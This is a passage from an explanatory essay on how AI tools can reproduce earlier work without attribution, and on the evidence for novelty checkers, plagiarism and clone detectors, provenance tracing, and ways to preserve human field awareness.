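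The measurement also has to cover what matters to the user. The shoulder test did not show whether the shirt would work on people with other body shapes or survive washing. A specialist might know from earlier products that these are common problems and ask for more tests. A novice could ask the AI for a list of common problems, but would struggle to tell whether the list was missing something important.

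Like tests of code, this kind of measurement can't show whether a design is new. Researchers had already published two systems, Laytex and OptiSense, that help designers choose sensor positions for tracking the shoulder. To publish the new layout as an invention, the junior designer would have to compare it with the layouts from those systems.

People often want a poster, avatar or building that works and is recognisably their own, but some who use AI for creative work say they find it hard to tell where borrowing begins. One participant in the avatar experiment said of the generated images, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". The participant knew which image they had copied, but not which earlier pictures it might resemble. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also cite Lewis, who used ChatGPT as an art teacher and found it difficult to separate inspiration from copying.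 These personal accounts don't show how often AI users copy an existing work by accident.

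## Replacing or preserving the missing knowledge

To catch derivative work, a reviewer has to know the source, suspect a copy and see the match. Software can do some of this for people who lack field awareness, or people can try to keep enough knowledge to do it themselves. Software now finds hidden sources fairly well but judges novelty badly. There is much less evidence about how to preserve people's knowledge, and most of what has been written on it is advice.

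### How an automated novelty check works

*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a typical system. The system picks out the contributions a paper claims, turns them into search queries, retrieves and filters earlier papers, compares them with each contribution, and writes a report that quotes its evidence. Its developers ran it on more than 500 highly rated submissions to ICLR 2026, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related papers that authors overlook. However, *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that outsiders could not reproduce OpenNovelty because it relied on a search service that was not yet public.

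A journal can run such a check on every submission, so no one has to suspect a problem first. The result depends on whether the search finds the source and whether the comparison reveals the match.

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, tested the search step in 2026. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers used language models to merge two to four scientific articles into a new one, then asked six teams to find the originals among 100,000 articles. On average, the best system found 85.4% of the sources in its first ten results and 96.3% in its first hundred. Another team's best system found 67.1% in its first ten. The winning team searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages.

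Real cases would be harder. The organisers chose 200 test documents partly because their sources were still traceable, and every source was in the collection. The systems also return ten papers even when an article is original, so someone still has to compare the article with those papers.

In *Idea2Prior*, Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) tested tools on the harder task of finding one particular paper from a description of an idea. Their own system had the paper among its first five results for 16 of 30 descriptions (53%), compared with 43% for ChatGPT's Deep Research and 37% for Gemini's. The ChatGPT figure includes one success that the researchers credited by convention and did not observe.

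Some of the descriptions covered the same ten papers at different levels of detail. With the vaguer wording, Idea2Prior found two of the papers instead of five and Gemini found one instead of three, while ChatGPT found three either way. Ten papers is a very small sample, but the results suggest that people who can describe an idea precisely find more relevant papers with a search tool. Someone new to a field may not know which details to include.

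Even a perfect search covers only the collection it searches, and *NoveltyScope* (2026) acknowledges that this limits its own assessments. For example, a search of papers published since 2000 could correctly find no match for the 1972 tantalum–chromium oxide.

### Useful evidence, poor verdicts

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether language models can judge novelty once they have the relevant papers. They took 1,381 research ideas from ICLR submissions and used the reviewers' scores to label each one from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then labelled 277 of the ideas. For each idea, the models received the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average.

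No model correctly labelled any of the 15 ideas that were not novel. GPT-5 did best, scoring 17.2 out of 100 on macro F1, which rewards finding the ideas that belong in each category and leaving out those that don't. Labelling every idea "somewhat novel" would have scored about 10.

But the models' explanations included most of the points reviewers had made about existing work, and very few invented ones. A model could list the overlaps and still call the idea fairly novel. The detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tested recognised far more copies when given the source, perhaps because they had only one paper to compare and every copy was deliberate. Reviewers may therefore do better to ignore a novelty checker's score and read the papers and passages it finds.

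In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were similarly generous. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The AI judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. Even the best judge, which could search the web, had a correlation no higher than 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

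All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can help. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences beat the existing judges by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agreed with each other. But a model trained on expert ratings may also learn the experts' mistakes, such as rating a copy as novel because they don't know its source.

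### When the generator and the checker share gaps

A checker may miss the same sources as the system that produced the work. Suppose an AI research agent has 100 ideas that repeat earlier papers. It searches for each one and drops the 60 whose sources it finds. If a journal then runs the same search on the other 40, it will find none of their sources.

A second search that independently finds 60% of sources would catch 24 of the 40 that the first search missed. But if both searches use an index that lacks 25 of the original 100 sources, the second search can catch at most 15. A journal that tested its checker on ordinary copies might measure a 60% success rate and wrongly expect the same rate for the agent's papers.

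For example, a referee who ran MatterGen's own novelty filter would have missed the 1972 oxide just as the team did.

Checking for earlier work with the same model can also help, because a model that reproduces a paper from its training data may be able to name that paper when asked. GPT-5 Pro named Noga Alon's paper on error-correcting codes once its users asked about earlier work. Gaps shared by the model that produces a result and the model that checks it may therefore matter more when the result is reinvented than when it is reused without attribution.

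The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' study rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a 9-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference. This suggests that AI judges are biased towards AI ideas, but it does not show that they miss the same sources as the models that generated those ideas. To test that, researchers could give the same copied proposals to checkers built on the generator's model and to checkers built on other models.

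Using several tools may reduce the problem. When Yang and colleagues compared their three tools in pairs, only 6% to 34% of the top five results matched, depending on the pair and how detailed the descriptions were. Tools that return such different papers may also miss different ones, though they could all still miss the paper that matters.

### AI critiques for a reviewer who knows less

An AI critic could point out problems that a reviewer would not notice alone. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on tasks with right answers, such as finding bugs in code. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI critiques help people judge novelty. *NoveltyScope* includes arguments for a higher and a lower novelty score and checks quotations against the source text, but an AI system chooses the score.

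Critiques might work well for judging novelty, because a non-specialist can often check a claim that a method already appears in a specific section of an earlier paper. The reviewer would still have to recognize that two methods with different names are the same. If a critique reports no earlier work, the reviewer has nothing to check.

In a fair test, newcomers to a field would review original and copied proposals, half of them with critiques. Some critiques would wrongly accuse an original proposal of copying, so the researchers could see whether critiques helped people catch more copies or only led them to believe more accusations.

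### Clone detectors

With software that finds semantic clones, a reviewer could learn that `order_value` does the same job as `total_price`. A typical detector turns two functions into vectors, and a classifier trained on labelled pairs predicts whether they do the same job. A team can run the detector on every change before merging.

*Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual tests exaggerate how well clone detectors work. The most widely used dataset covers 43 jobs, such as sorting an array, and researchers have usually tested detectors on the same jobs they were trained on, using different pairs of functions. The best detectors reach F1 scores of up to 97.8% in such tests. When Kitsios and colleagues tested three purpose-built detectors on jobs that were not in the training data, their F1 scores fell by 31% on average.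 Scores for general language models fell by only about 3%, but no system of either kind scored above 71.5%.

Results also depend on the data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) reports F1 scores above 90% on one family of datasets. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) had ChatGPT summarise functions written in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, then converted the summaries to vectors and compared them. One conversion method caught 31% of clones and wrongly flagged 16% of non-clone pairs. Another caught 93% but wrongly flagged all the non-clone pairs.

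A tool that looks for duplicate code has to compare each new function with every existing one, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. In a code base with 5,000 functions, a 1% rate would produce about 50 for each new function. A useful tool therefore has to show only the few closest matches, and a developer must then decide whether the duplication is deliberate.

### Licence scanners and source tracing

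A licence scanner usually looks for licence texts and copyright notices in a project's files. Code from an AI agent often lacks them, so the scanner has to match the code itself to a known project and then look up that project's licence.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) describes a system for the matching step. The system first uses vectors to select 100 similar pieces of code, which is fast even in a huge collection, and then compares fingerprints. To make a fingerprint, it removes comments and spaces, cuts the code into overlapping runs of five characters, converts each run into a number, and keeps the smallest number in every group of four neighbouring runs. Two files that share a long enough passage will share some of these numbers. Once the system finds a match, it can show the code's author and licence.

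*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a different approach, which looks for exact matches between a model's output and the model's full training data. It takes only seconds, but changing a variable name breaks the match. Gurioli and colleagues compared the two systems on fragments from 100,000 pieces of code, some with renamed variables and functions. A system would score 100% if the true source always came first in its results and 50% if it always came second:

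| Length of fragment | Gurioli and colleagues | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| 30 tokens | 68.9% | 39.2% |
| 60 tokens (about six lines) | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| 480 tokens | 99.3% | 67.3% |

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Gurioli and colleagues used renaming in only half of their own system's tests and apparently in all of OLMoTrace's. They also left out more heavily rewritten code because it may not have a single identifiable source. The figures therefore don't cover semantic clones, and they don't measure whether the system reports the right licence.

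Both approaches also need access to the training data, which most leading AI companies do not publish. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because their developer publishes it. Even with the data, a failed search is hard to interpret. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) examined passages that a model found highly predictable, which can be a sign of copying, and found no match in the training data for 30% to 60% of them.

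### Ways to keep the knowledge in people

People could do some tasks without AI to maintain their field awareness, but nobody seems to have measured whether this works. At the speeds that Oertel and colleagues recorded, someone who wrote every fifth program by hand would spend about 14% more time than someone who used AI for all of them. This percentage would be higher with a faster AI agent. People would also have to choose tasks that expose them to existing work, such as comparing libraries or searching for papers.

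Reading about earlier work before asking AI for ideas should make it easier to recognise that work when it reappears in the output. It could also help people describe what they are looking for. To limit design fixation, people could sketch some ideas before they read, and use AI last. This too is advice, as no trial seems to have compared different orders of these steps.

Some mathematicians have developed their own habits for working with AI. According to Jiang and colleagues, Martin Hairer looks for flaws in AI output, traces its sources, rewrites it in his own words, and discloses AI use that affects the mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman uses AI for routine work and checks the results independently. Tracing sources should help with field awareness in particular, because it requires reading them, but neither mathematician's method has been tested in a trial.

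The closest trial with a measured effect is in design. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 20 mechanical designers who were new to generative AI to use it to design an engine bracket. Some had a voice assistant that a hidden person controlled. One version asked questions, such as why the AI might have generated a certain shape. Another prompted the designers to plan and to sketch the forces on the bracket. In a third, experts from the software company Autodesk helped in whatever way they chose.

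Gmeiner and colleagues found that designers with an assistant produced more feasible brackets than those without one. The assistant's questions helped less when a designer had already settled on a wrong assumption, and the assistant sometimes increased overreliance. The study measured feasibility, so it doesn't show whether the brackets were novel or whether the designers knew about existing ones. Still, an assistant could ask whether a supplier already sells something similar, which might prompt a search even if the designer knew of no such product.

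AI tools could also show similar existing work next to their output, as OLMoTrace does with matching documents. No trial seems to have tested whether this helps people recognise copies or remember the sources. Melumad's results suggest that links alone may not be enough. Reviewers would need less effort to use matching passages shown side by side, and they might learn about existing work as they read them.

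### The cost of specialist reviewers

Specialists have the best record of recognising sources, but even the Yang–Mills committee needs more of them. At an hour each, 1,000 manuscripts would take a journal 1,000 hours of specialist time, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts often took longer than an hour. Software could do part of the work. Yang and colleagues report an average cost of about 9.5 cents per search in a small sample, so 1,000 searches would cost about $95. But if each search returned five papers and a reviewer spent five minutes comparing each one with the manuscript, the comparisons would take about 417 hours. The reviewer could be less specialised, since the software would already have found the possible sources.

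### Rules that make someone responsible

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference in the Netherlands. Sixteen researchers wrote it, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,000 people have signed it. It holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for "the completeness and accuracy of citations to relevant prior work". It says authors should look for the sources behind a result and state openly when they cannot attribute it satisfactorily. It also warns that automation could permanently destroy "broader understanding of the field".

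Its recommendations are voluntary. They give authors a reason to search, but authors who don't know the field may still search badly. Nobody can guarantee a complete list of earlier work, so authors could at best show which searches they ran and whom they asked.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, proposes a stricter rule. Authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, one that is "correct and properly attributed". Tao would apply this even to computer-verified proofs. He does not object to handing some of the search to AI, and discloses that he used it for the essay's literature search.

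A talk is a good test of whether authors understand their result, but a weaker test of whether they know who had it first. Mary Tai could presumably have given a clear talk on the trapezoidal rule. A talk would expose a missing source only if someone in the audience knew the source, as Steven Miller would have if OpenAI had presented its sphere-packing proof to him. Requiring talks would therefore work best if the audience included specialists from several fields, which again takes up scarce experts' time.

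Chess players trust a computer's moves even when no grandmaster can explain them, because the program wins games. But checking that a proof works does not show who had the idea first.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. He argues that scientists who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research. This seems right as an account of responsibility. If an AI-written paper leaves out its main source, a person can apologise, correct the paper and face consequences in a sense that an AI agent can't.

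However, authors can be responsible for attribution without being able to check it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* argues that misattribution is built into how language models generate text. If so, honest authors who do not know the field will still publish uncredited ideas. Nobody seems to have measured whether rules like these lead authors to credit more sources.

### Whether people can outsource field awareness

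People once needed to be good at arithmetic to keep accounts, but most now leave it to machines. Some people think researchers can do the same with field awareness, since computers can store and search far more papers than anyone can read. On this view, time spent memorizing the literature would be better spent on new problems. The case for ending most human code review relies partly on similar reasoning.

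Others argue that someone must still know enough to question the tool. A calculator gives a complete answer, and a user who knows that 50 × 50 is 2,500 can tell that 48 × 52 is not 249.6. But a literature search may miss relevant papers, and only someone who already knows some of them would notice.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, see AI as a natural continuation of earlier tools, but note that earlier automation mostly affected secondary tasks, such as communicating results, whereas AI can generate the ideas themselves. They also describe the "smell" of a proof, the first impression that experienced mathematicians form before checking each step. This impression depends partly on a sense of which parts are new compared with earlier work. Tao warns that AI can write proofs so smoothly that readers no longer see which steps were difficult.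 This could make even a knowledgeable reader less likely to suspect that an idea came from somewhere else.

Supporters of outsourcing could reply that few people check their calculators, because engineers have already tested them. Similarly, a small group of auditors could test novelty checkers by submitting copied papers, and ordinary reviewers could rely on the results. Tao takes a middle position and suggests that journals could use automatic filters to flag missing attribution but must keep human referees.

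An experiment could have specialists and newcomers check the same documents for copied work, with and without a good search tool. The results would support outsourcing only if newcomers with the tool caught about as many copies as specialists with it, without making many more false accusations. The copies would have to include some from obscure sources and some produced by AI systems that had already searched for precedents. The results would support preserving field awareness only if specialists caught clearly more copies than newcomers using the same tool. The case for preservation would also require evidence that practice without AI, or some other remedy, preserves the knowledge.

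Even then, the benefit might not justify the extra time. Suppose that 24 of 100 documents are derivative, that a newcomer with the tool catches 85% of them, and that a specialist who spends an extra hour on each document catches 95%. The specialist would catch 2.4 more in 100 extra hours, or one for every 42 hours. If the catch rates were 50% and 75% instead, each additional catch would take about 17 hours. That could be well worth the time for an important proof, but probably not for a helper function.

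Outsourcing would still require some people to know the field. Auditors could draw test cases at random from an archive, including papers they had never heard of, but this would not reveal sources missing from the archive. To find those, they would need someone who remembered an unscanned journal or an abandoned project.
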